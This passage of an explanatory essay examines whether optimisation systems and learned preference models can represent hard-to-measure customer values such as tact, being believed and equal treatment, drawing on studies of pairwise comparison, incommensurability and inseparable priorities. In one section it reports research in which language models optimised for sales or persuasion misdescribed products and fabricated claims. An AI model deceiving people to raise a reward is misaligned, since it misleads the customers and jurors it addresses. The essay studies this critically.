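# Can optimisation systems account for customer values that are hard to measure? The evidence from preference elicitation

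## What customers value and how an optimising system represents it

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people prefer, by asking them or by observing what they do. Economists and marketers have long studied it. It now matters to software too, because many of the programs that rank products, set prices, schedule deliveries and answer complaints are optimisation systems, meaning that they pick the action with the highest score. Price and delivery time are easy to include in a score, but soft values are represented poorly or not at all. Soft values are things customers care about that are hard to define formally or measure directly, such as tact, good taste and fair treatment.

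Suppose an online retailer uses an automated assistant to handle returns. A customer writes that her boots arrived with a split sole. The assistant can refund her at once, ask for a photograph, hold the refund until someone inspects the boots, or refuse. The retailer scores the assistant on the cost of each case, the time it takes, and the customer's final satisfaction rating from one to five. She wants her money quickly, so her wishes partly match the score. She also wants the retailer to believe her and to treat her like everyone else with split boots, but neither wish appears in the score.

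The example is invented but close to a real case. The payments company Klarna runs an assistant on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI lists refunds and returns among its tasks. OpenAI reports that in its first month the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the time to resolve an errand from 11 minutes to under 2, and matched human agents on satisfaction score. These are a supplier's figures about its own product. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that cost was "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He did not give up on the assistant. In a later account in Customer Experience Dive, he says that an AI agent could take over because so many customers asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid. His remark about quality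 is one executive's judgement and does not prove the early satisfaction score wrong.

Retailers hesitate to trust every customer because some returns are fraudulent. Happy Returns, a UPS company that processes returns for clothing brands, computes a risk score from shoppers' behaviour, and Retail Dive reports that a high score delays the refund until the return is reviewed. According to CBS News' *How retailers are using AI to stop return fraud*, the system flags about 1% of returns, and the company confirms fraud in roughly 13.5% of those. Out of 10,000 returns, then, it flags about 100, and some 86 of those customers wait although nobody has shown that they cheated. Past fraud at a customer's physical address can also raise the score, so a previous tenant's fraud could count against the current one. Staff make the final decision, so an honest customer who is flagged mostly faces a delay.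 Handling time measures that delay but not the fact that the customer was suspected of fraud.

*A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) pooled earlier studies and separated the fairness of the outcome (the refund), of the procedure, and of the personal treatment. Satisfaction with the handling of one complaint depended most on the outcome. Satisfaction with the company as a whole, which does more to keep customers loyal, depended slightly more on personal treatment. A rating box at the end of a chat records satisfaction with that one complaint, so it reflects the refund more than the personal treatment. Speed matters too. In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 US consumers reported by Chain Store Age, 60% said they would probably use an AI agent that could process a return instantly, while 22% worried that it would not understand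 their issue. Ada, which promotes such agents, paid for the survey.

### Objective, proxy and preference model

An objective is a rule that assigns a number to every possible action. The retailer's objective might be the expected rating minus the cost and the handling time, each multiplied by a weight that someone at the company chose. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what the company wants. Handling time is a fairly close proxy for not wasting the customer's time. The rating is a looser proxy for the customer's satisfaction, since many customers close the window without giving one.

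A retailer that wants its score to reflect tact can add a preference model, a statistical model that predicts which option people will prefer. People read two replies to the same complaint and say which is better. The model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction for a new reply becomes one more term in the score. Developers who use such a model to train an AI system call it a reward model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes human rankings of this kind as a partial encoding of human values. The prediction is still a proxy for what customers value, because it estimates what the people comparing replies would pick, and they may not be the retailer's customers.

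The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and makes the chance of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If two replies have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Analysts mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from people's choices. If 73 of 100 people prefer the reply with an apology to the reply without one, the apology is worth about one point, provided that the model's conditions hold. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero, and comparisons alone can't show whether the better of two replies was any good.

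### How a value outside the score gets lost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things a person values when a machine's score omits them. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, more of each is better, and a shared limit on resources forces trade-offs among them. The machine maximises a score that includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included one, so the optimisation would not have settled.

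*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the example of a content feed with four attributes. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, the measure that the system optimises. As the proxy keeps rising, total value across the four attributes rises at first, levels off, and then falls.

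The returns assistant can be modelled in the same way, with four attributes: low cost, speed, believing the customer and equal treatment. Each has a minimum of zero. Total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100, as in the content example. A balanced service with 5 on each attribute has a total value of 20. If the system is scored only on low cost and speed, the maximum score puts each of those at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, but total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

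How far this applies to a real returns desk depends on which attributes compete under the shared limit. Believing customers competes with cost, since some of them lie. Courtesy hardly does, because a polite sentence costs about as much to generate with a language model as a rude one, so the theorem gives no reason for courtesy to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that driving the unmentioned attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their stronger result, that the loss can be arbitrarily large, requires an omitted attribute that can fall very far and whose decline gains elsewhere cannot offset.

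Cross and colleagues report a further objection, which Neth raised in 2026, that a proxy can respond to every attribute and merely be simpler than the real preferences. They answer that such proxies can also fail. In their railway example, a controller can set two switches in four ways, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes two trains collide, 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the collision 1.0 is right in three cases out of four, yet a system that maximises it chooses the collision. The example proves that a nearly correct proxy can be disastrous, but not that training tends to produce one.

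In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between pitches and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning pitches, either alone or combined with the task of predicting the customers' reasons. Neither method included a separate reward for accuracy. When Meta's Llama model learned from the reasons as well, the share of its pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The paper's headline figure of 14% is the relative increase, which amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. The commercial gain carried over to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. Alibaba's Qwen model won almost no extra sales when trained on the winning pitches alone, yet the share of its pitches that misdescribed the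 product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They cast small language models as prosecutors in historical London trials, gave each a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them almost entirely for raising a simulated juror's belief in guilt. Against a stubborn juror, training increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of their two main models, while fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the model was rewarded for the shift however it achieved it. The best trade-offs came from telling the model which tactics were acceptable, showing it some clean examples, and subtracting points for dishonest tactics. Subtracting points works only if someone can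 detect the dishonesty. The fixed list of evidence made fabrications fairly easy to detect, but a retailer has no comparable list for checking whether a customer felt believed.

### Why some values are hard to measure

Some customer values are hard to measure because people cannot put them into words. A shopper may know at once that a reply is in bad taste but be unable to give a rule for judging other replies. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this difficulty using 317 million real judgements of texts in seven fields, including software, law, journalism and fiction. They compared a model trained directly on texts and judgements with a model limited to written criteria and programs. The articulability gap is the difference in how well the two models predict the judgements. By their estimate, written criteria and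 programs capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The study did not cover customer service, so it provides no estimate for values such as tact at a returns desk.

Other values are easy to put into words but hard for a program to check. A human reader or a language model can apply the criterion "The reply does not accuse the customer of lying", but no fixed procedure can do so reliably, because even a polite request for a second photograph can imply an accusation. Spangher and colleagues call a criterion verifiable if a program can check it and articulable if someone can write it down for a reader or a language model to apply. By these definitions, whether the refund went out within a day is verifiable, but whether the reply was tactful is at best articulable.

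Some values may also be impossible to measure on the same scale as the others. Nobody knows how large a refund would make up for being called a liar, and some people would reject the question. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that, because human values are plural, no consistent formal object can represent them completely. This claim is contested. Cross and colleagues cite both a 2021 argument that reward maximisation can fully describe human preferences and later work that disputes that argument under particular formalisations.

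In practice, companies set exchange rates whether or not they believe in them. The Denver Gazette (2025) gives slightly different figures for Happy Returns, reporting that the company confirms fraud in about 10% of flagged returns, at an average of $261. That is about nine unconfirmed flags for every confirmed one, or one customer with an unconfirmed flag for every $29 of fraud caught. The company set this rate, and it doesn't show what the nine customers would have accepted.

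### Representing, revealing and surviving

Whether a system can account for a soft value breaks down into three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

Equal treatment is a useful test of whether a model can represent a value. The retailer could define it as making the same decision when the evidence is the same, and a program could check a month of records for it. But equal treatment cannot be judged from a single conversation, so a score that grades conversations one at a time cannot represent it, however good the data.

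Gelbrich and Roschk note that customers may not separate a favourable outcome from respectful treatment, because a full refund itself looks like a friendly act. If a model represents respect as a separate variable, customers' answers about respect would then be partly about money.

A preference model may predict people's judgements well on ordinary replies but badly on the unusual ones a system finds when it searches for the highest score. Testing the model's accuracy on ordinary replies beforehand cannot rule this out.

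The methods of elicitation differ first of all in what they write down.

| Method | What it records | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A judgement of one item on a scale | Four stars for the chat |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two items is better | The reply with the apology beats the one without |
| Choice among described options | Which bundle of attributes a person picks | Refund in one day with a photo check, or in five days without |
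| Interview | Reasons and episodes, in the person's own words | "They acted as if I had broken them" |
| Observed behaviour | What a person did | She never ordered again |

The first four methods yield stated preferences, which are what a person says she prefers. Observed behaviour yields revealed preferences, which an analyst infers from what she did. Asking lets the researcher separately vary features that always occur together in the shop. If every fast refund also comes with a friendly message, no amount of sales data will show which of the two brought customers back. In a survey, the researcher can offer one without the other and estimate a value for each (its part-worth). Observed behaviour has the advantage that the customer's own money was at stake.

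Asking customers can partly measure values that are hard to quantify. *Encouraging Brand Evangelism Through Failure Attribution and Recovery Justice* had online shoppers rate statements such as "The employees gave a fair amount of concern to my problem", which produces a number for personal treatment. This does not show whether the number would still reflect how customers felt they were treated once a retailer trained an assistant to raise it.

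Different kinds of evidence can establish different things. An argument or proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show that customers meet them. A laboratory experiment can establish a cause under the conditions its designers set. Surveys and interviews record what people report, and tests of trained models measure performance on a specified task. Records of deployed systems show what happened to real customers, but often with no comparison group to show why.

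## Arguments and proofs about what ratings and comparisons can reveal

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person picked, but not why. Some philosophers argue that this omission matters, and that certain values have no common scale, so a score cannot capture them. Computer scientists have proved narrower results showing that, under stated assumptions, some concerns have no effect on comparison data, however many questions a company asks.

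### What a preference leaves out

Formally, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it a thin concept because it shows that one option is better but not in what respect. (AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems follow human values.) Tact, humour and honesty are thick concepts, because calling a reply tactful, for example, both describes and praises it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from judgements like these, so the preferences alone are a poor guide to what those people would want in a new situation.

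Suppose two customers both prefer an immediate refund to being asked for a photograph. The first wants her money quickly, and the second wants the shop to take her word. The shop then tries a new reply that gives an immediate refund but adds that the company has logged the claim for fraud monitoring. The first customer is content, but the second feels insulted. The shop could not have predicted this difference from their earlier answers, which showed the same preference.

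A researcher could distinguish the two customers by asking more questions that vary speed and trust separately, then give each value its own weight in the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this but doubt that it is enough. A weighted sum assumes that people can always trade one value against another. It also treats values as features that a program can read off an option. To judge whether a reply was helpful, however, a reader has to work out what the customer was trying to do and whether the reply brought them closer to doing it. Language models weaken this objection about features, as the paper partly concedes, because they seem to approximate the meaning of many evaluative words without anyone defining them.

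The problem is harder when analysts infer values from observed behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may value apples more, or she may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. Analysts reject that hypothesis because of what they assume about people, not because of the purchase data.

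Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with everything else that influences a choice. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the preference data look the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. They propose thick models of value, which are structured representations meant to separate lasting values from impulses, fads and addictions, and to keep the reasons that connect one value to another. For example, an assistant with such a model would find out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They describe the approach in a table as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is not independent support.

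A footnote in *Full-Stack Alignment* argues, more practically, that because the number of possible comparisons is infinite, somebody has to choose which to ask, and that choice requires a view of what people might value. To learn whether a person cares about integrity, one must already know that questions setting truth against kindness are relevant. Similarly, a retailer will not learn how much being believed matters to customers at the returns desk if it never asks people to compare a reply that accepts the customer's account with one that does not.

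But a model built from stated reasons also loses information. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss part of what guides people's judgements of humour and creative writing. Comparisons capture some of what is missing, because a person can pick the funnier line without being able to explain why. If a company replaced comparisons with articulated values, its model would probably represent customers' reasons more accurately but their taste less accurately.

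Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback mostly work with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and report that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample leans towards preferences because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, most of which are about training on human feedback. Their annotators also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.22 on whether a paper defines value and was 0.47 on whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, so the 82% figure is more reliable than the 79%.

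### Values without a common scale

If every option has a score, then for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. Some philosophers deny that the values of options can always be compared this way. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one but not better than the other. The reasoning behind this test is called the small-improvement argument, and Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) contains its best-known statement.

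A customer needs boots. The staff of one shop know her and take their time, while another shop sells the same boots for less but offers no service. After thinking it over, she cannot say that either shop is better. The cheaper shop then takes one euro off. She prefers that shop with the discount to the same shop without it, but she still cannot say that it is better than the first shop. The two shops were therefore not equal for her, because if they had been, even the smallest improvement to the cheaper shop would have made it the better one. A score can only rank one shop above the other or rank them equal, so it cannot represent her judgement.

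Chang proposes that the shops can still be compared, through a fourth relation she calls being on a par. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the more neutral term "preferential gap" for a pair of options when a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experimental studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that such incomplete preferences occur.

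The step from "she cannot say which is better" to "neither is better" is weak, because the customer may just not know which is better. Perhaps the warm shop is worth four euros more to her than the cheap one, but she cannot detect so small a difference. One euro off would then leave her as unsure as before. Donald Regan defended the comparability of all values in a 1997 collection that Chang edited. Chang replies that when a person compares a cup of coffee with a cup of tea for how good they taste to her, she is the authority, and it is hard to name a fact she is missing. That reply works less well for shops, because a customer may not know how much she will mind the cold service when she has to bring the boots back.

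John Broome, writing in the same collection, argued that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, since no exact number of hairs marks where "bald" stops applying. On his view, the cheap shop is clearly better at some prices and clearly worse at others. The question has no definite answer for a range of prices in between, and a change of one euro does not move the shop out of that range. Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by an arbitrary ruling and lose nothing, whereas someone who tosses a coin over a hard choice still has the conflict that made it hard.

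These positions disagree about what a company is estimating when it builds a score. If customers are ignorant of their own preferences, one correct score exists and their answers are noisy evidence of it. If "better" is vague, a range of scores fits equally well. If some options are on a par, no single number is right. The company can use an interval in all three cases, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list interval-valued utilities among the alternatives to a single score. Suppose the warm service is worth between €5 and €15 to the customer. A system could recommend the warm shop when it costs less than €5 extra, the cheap one when the difference exceeds €15, and show her both when the difference is in between.

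In multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the analyst helps the customer construct an exchange rate between warmth and money instead of assuming that she already has one. He asks whether she would pay €3 more for the warm shop, or €30. He shows her where her answers conflict and lets her revise them until she has a rule she accepts. If the value of a discount doesn't depend on how warm the shop is, and the value of warmth doesn't depend on the price, the rule can be a sum with one term for each attribute.

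This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that soft values can never enter a score, because people make such trade-offs whenever they pay extra for a shop they like. It does not refute the small-improvement argument, because the customer settled on the exchange rate during the interview, and the gap in her preferences existed until then. Some people also refuse to name a rate at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude only that learning a score is unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to combine their values. Choosing between a one-day refund with a photo check and a five-day refund without one probably falls within those limits, but a policy on when to treat a customer as a liar may not.

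### When comparisons fit a single score

The small-improvement argument also predicts a pattern in the data that the Bradley–Terry model rules out. For example, 98 of 100 answers might favour the cheap shop with a euro off over the same shop without it, while answers split evenly between the warm shop and each version of the cheap shop. Under the model, an even split gives the warm shop and the undiscounted cheap shop the same score, so the discounted shop should beat the warm shop as often as it beats its undiscounted version, 98 times in 100 rather than 50.

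*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition. Comparison data fit a Bradley–Terry score exactly when we can assign each option a positive number such that the odds of A beating B equal A's number divided by B's. The example fails this condition because the warm shop has even odds against both the discounted and the undiscounted shop, so all three would need the same number. But the discounted shop has odds of 49 to 1 against the undiscounted one, so its number would have to be 49 times as large.

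A company that fits the model anyway still gets scores, and nothing in the scores themselves warns of the problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove what they are. The standard fitting procedure looks for the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, measuring closeness pair by pair with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. For the three shops, the result depends heavily on which pairs the company happened to ask about:

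| Comparison | Actual answers | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, discount pair ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted over undiscounted cheap shop | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Discounted cheap shop over warm shop | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| Warm shop over undiscounted cheap shop | 50% | 67% | 81% |

In the fitted scores, one euro turns a two-to-one lead for the warm shop into a two-to-one lead for the cheap one, although the euro changed nobody's answer. The swing is larger in the last column, even though the customers are the same and only the company's choice of questions has changed.

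However, a failed fit does not prove incommensurability. The same percentages would result if half the customers firmly preferred the warm shop, half firmly preferred the cheap one, and nobody found the choice hard. To tell whether customers disagree with each other or individually find the choice hard, a researcher has to question the same people repeatedly or let them answer that they cannot decide.

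A good fit is weak evidence too. Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparison data automatically fit a Bradley–Terry score if the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently. A reply's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers, so a reply three times as common among winners scores about 1.1. They point out that developers can arrange this on purpose by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. If a retailer made its data this way, the data would fit perfectly whatever its customers valued.

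With a finite number of answers, the difficulty of learning the scores depends on how lopsided the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the options. Learning the scores takes more answers when preferences are nearly even. If no comparisons link a reply that apologises to one that refunds quickly, either directly or through a chain of other replies, we cannot tell from the data how their scores relate.

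### What ratings add

Ratings can supply the zero point that scores from comparisons lack. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item, and estimate the neutral item's score along with the others. Items that score above neutral should receive favourable ratings on average, and those below it unfavourable ones. How meaningful this zero point is depends on the raters' sense of what counts as neutral.

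Whether mixing ratings and comparisons also makes the scores more accurate depends on what the company asks and what it wants to know. Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items with known true scores and a fixed budget of questions. When a rating and a comparison counted the same against the budget and the program chose items at random, accuracy was similar whether the budget went to ratings, to comparisons or half to each, though comparisons did slightly better.

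Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone in a different setting, where a few items were far better than the rest, errors about the best items counted most, and a comparison used up three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The program first used part of the budget for ratings to find the promising items, then mostly compared those with each other. In one run, with items in five known groups, accuracy (a correlation with the true scores that gives extra weight to the best items) rose from about 0.6 with either kind of question alone to more than 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget did about as well.

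The explanation is plausible for a customer-service desk. Ratings take little effort and quickly weed out the bad replies, but the good ones may all get five stars, and only a direct comparison would then separate them. Such a large improvement may not carry over, though. The run that produced it had a budget equal to 100,000 ratings for 100 items, or 1,000 per item, and a program that followed the assumed model generated the answers. Fageot and colleagues call it unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of one item from one user. Their method also scores each item separately, so it does not help with values that depend on how the company treats several customers together.

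### Concerns about a whole policy

Equal treatment is one value that is hard to measure. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model one person as having several priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules, meaning policies that fix an answer for every case. Keeney and Raiffa's tradition eventually combines a person's objectives into one overall utility, whereas Flanigan and Si keep the priorities separate and let them conflict.

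Some priorities are separable, meaning that one can judge each case on its own. Keeping costs down is separable because €5 is cheaper than €10 no matter what other customers receive. A priority is inseparable if the better answer in one case depends on what the policy does in others. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and related models correspond exactly to the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided.

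Suppose two customers, Lena and Omar, have late parcels, and the shop will pay each of them either €10 or €5. The shop hires a judge to help train its system, and she wants only for both customers to get the same amount. The system asks her whether Lena should get €10 or €5, without mentioning Omar. The judge wants Lena to get whatever Omar gets, but she doesn't know what that will be and considers both amounts equally likely. Either answer has the same chance of producing equal treatment, so she picks at random. She does the same when asked about Omar. After a thousand questions, her answers about each customer are evenly split, just as they would be if she did not care how the shop treats anyone.

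Flanigan and Si prove the general result. They call a priority perfectly inseparable if, for every question about a single case, half of the possible policies favour one answer and half favour the other by the same margin. Even with unlimited data, a learner could not tell from a person's answers whether she has such a priority. Its weight is not statistically identifiable, so no learning method can recover it from her answers.

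In the proof, to get from a view about policies to an answer about Lena, the judge has to combine her reasons across everything that might happen to Omar. Flanigan and Si assume only that she gives no possible policy special standing. Whether she, for example, averages the reasons or attends only to the strongest one, the collection of reasons for €10 mirrors the collection for €5, so the two sides cancel.

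The loss becomes serious when the judge also has a weaker, separable priority. Say that 90% of her concern is for equal treatment. The other 10% is a mild wish to be generous to Lena, a regular customer, and thrifty with Omar, who is new. The four possible policies then have these values for her:

| Payments | Equal treatment | Favouring the regular customer | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena €10, Omar €10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
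| Lena €5, Omar €5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Lena €10, Omar €5 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Lena €5, Omar €10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her concern for equality cancels out of each separate answer and leaves only the mild wish, so she tends to choose €10 for Lena and €5 for Omar. The system fits her answers without error but adopts a policy worth 0.10 to her when one worth 0.95 was available. In Flanigan and Si's version, a person who is mostly egalitarian but slightly favours her family gets a rule that gives everything to her relatives.

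Priorities that are inseparable, but not perfectly so, do affect the answers, but the system can infer them incorrectly. Flanigan and Si show this with a person who wants two goods to be divided almost equally between two recipients. In a delivery version of this example, a shop has two express slots, and the judge thinks the larger of two towns should get 60% of such slots and the smaller town 40%. Her penalty for a policy is the sum of the squared distances from these targets. One slot each is almost ideal, with a penalty of 0.02. The penalty is 0.32 if both slots go to the larger town and 0.72 if both go to the smaller town.

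If the system asks her about each slot separately, she picks the larger town both times. Choosing the larger town saves 0.70 if the other slot goes to the smaller town, and choosing the smaller town saves 0.30 if the other slot goes to the larger one, so the larger town is better on average. The system therefore learns to send everything to the larger town, which by her own measure is sixteen times worse than the even split she would have accepted.

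The theorem applies to people who reason as the model assumes, so how often anything like this happens with real judges is an open question. A real judge probably has expectations about what the shop pays. If she believes it usually pays €10, she will lean towards that answer because it is more likely to treat Lena and Omar alike. Her concern for equality then does affect her answers, but a system that assumes separability would attribute this effect to generosity. Exact cancellation is a limiting case, and this kind of distortion seems more likely to be the problem in practice.

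Different questions would avoid this problem. If the system tells the judge that Omar got €10 and then asks about Lena, the judge immediately answers €10. If it shows her the four policies side by side, she picks one that gives both customers the same amount. But the number of policies doubles with each additional customer, so for 20 customers with late parcels there are more than a million.

Flanigan and Si therefore suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, translating these into formulas, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They call this priority-aware learning but have not tested it. They acknowledge that the translation can go wrong. Estimating the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority would also still require questions about more than one case. For equal treatment, though, the argument for using words is strong, because people can easily say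 "pay them the same", which a thousand comparisons of single payments failed to convey.

### Forced answers and indecision

Most comparison tasks require the judge to pick one option. Versions of the Bradley–Terry model have allowed ties since the 1960s, but a tie can reflect two different states of mind. The judge may see no reason to favour either option, as with two nearly identical apologies, or she may have strong reasons on both sides, as with a customer who has a plausible story and a history of doubtful claims. Flanigan and Si call the first state indifference and the second conflict.

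Their model tells them apart by adding up the evidence for each option separately. If the total is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sides are close, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a preference. Applied to the boots, with the threshold for indifference at 0.02 and conflict defined as a difference of less than a quarter of the total, the model gives the following results:

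| Choice | Evidence for each option | State | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical apologies | 0.005 and 0.005 | Indifference | 0 |
| Warm shop or cheap shop | 0.40 and 0.40 | Conflict | 0 |
| Warm shop or cheap shop with €1 off | 0.40 and 0.43 | Conflict | 0.03 |
| Cheap shop without or with €1 off | 0 and 0.03 | Preference | 0.03 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a forced answer depends only on the last column. A choice between two apologies that nobody cares about and a choice that torments the judge both come out as 50%. The model also treats the last two rows alike, although the customer has a clear preference in one and is torn in the other. By keeping the two sides separate, Flanigan and Si reproduce the small-improvement pattern, in which a euro is enough to decide between two versions of the cheap shop but not between the cheap shop and the warm one. Their model does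 not settle whether conflict in this sense amounts to incommensurability, vagueness or ignorance.

There is some evidence that people are undecided when they answer such questions. Flanigan and Si coded 20 transcripts from an earlier interview study about who should receive a donated kidney, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging and open discomfort. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of the three comparisons. One of them said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The stakes are usually lower in customer service, so this kind of conflict is probably rarer there, and indifference may well be more common.

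Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people to measure how much error forced answers introduce. Each had a different set of weights on five features and answered questions about which of five candidates should receive something. When undecided, they tossed a coin, went by their most important feature, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. A learning program that assumed the ordinary Bradley–Terry model then misjudged the weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

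Its decisions suffered much less on average, losing 0.5% of the available value when people tossed a coin, 1.1% when they went by their most important feature, and 2.6% when they favoured candidates like themselves. But in the worst single case, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39%. In these simulations, forcing an answer did little harm for a company that only wants decent decisions in ordinary cases, but more for one that wants to read the weights as a statement of what people value, or that worries about customers with unusual cases.

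Letting the simulated people say they could not decide made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs to 2. The error was 0.16 for a program that received forced answers from people who behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A program that discarded the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34, because the questions it lost were not a random sample. After 25 questions, about as many as a person might tolerate, the program that used reports of indecision lost 0.03% of the available value on average, compared with 1.2% with forced answers.

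An answer of "I can't decide" is informative. A judge who picks the fast refund over the polite apology shows only that speed matters more to her in this case, by an unknown amount. If she says she can't decide, and the program knows roughly how close a call must be before she says so, the weights she gives to speed and politeness must lie within a narrow band. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely sped up learning, so one extra button would be enough. Forcing people to choose worked better only when indecision was extreme, and only on the generous assumption that they still chose as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

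These results come from simulated people, so they are not evidence about real customers. The simulated people followed the model that the learning program assumed, and they reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press the extra button to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the gains may be smaller when a program does not choose each question for its usefulness. The simulations also left out inseparable priorities. The judge in the parcel example could truthfully press "can't decide" for every question about Lena and Omar, and the system would still not learn that she wanted them both to get the same.

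## Laboratory experiments on how the question changes the stated preference

The simulated people in Flanigan and Si's tests had fixed weights before anyone questioned them, but many psychologists doubt that real people do. They think a person often works out a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) contrasts this idea of constructed preferences with decision theory's usual assumption that people have consistent preferences, which stay the same however a researcher asks about them. He cites an early example from Slovic and Lichtenstein, who offered people two bets, one with a large chance of a small prize and one with a smaller chance of a larger prize. People tended to choose the first bet but to set a higher selling price on the second.

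A system that learns from people's answers usually treats them as noisy measurements of a fixed preference. If that is right, the errors will average out as a company collects more answers. But if the question helps to produce the preference, more answers only give a more precise estimate of how people respond to that question. The choice between a rating box and a pairwise comparison then helps determine what the system optimises, whether or not the designers intended it.

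Some of the evidence for constructed preferences has not held up. Hsee's list includes the finding that people prefer different options when they choose one to accept than when they choose one to reject. In a close replication of that work with 1,026 participants, *Accentuation and compatibility* reports an overall effect of −0.01, which is practically zero. Two of the eight problems showed the predicted effect, two showed the opposite, and four showed none. Each claim about wording therefore needs its own evidence. The best-tested claim relevant here concerns whether people judge options one at a time or side by side.

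### One option at a time or two together

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors in a second-hand bookshop, ready to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The other had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Some students saw both and named a price for each, while the rest saw and priced only one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among those who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller dictionary.

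The second half of that result is weak by itself, since chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in ten. But the reversal as a whole, meaning the change in the price gap between the two conditions, was very unlikely to be chance. In all four experiments in the 1996 paper, which had between 98 and 202 participants, one half of the reversal missed the usual threshold for statistical significance while the reversal as a whole passed it.

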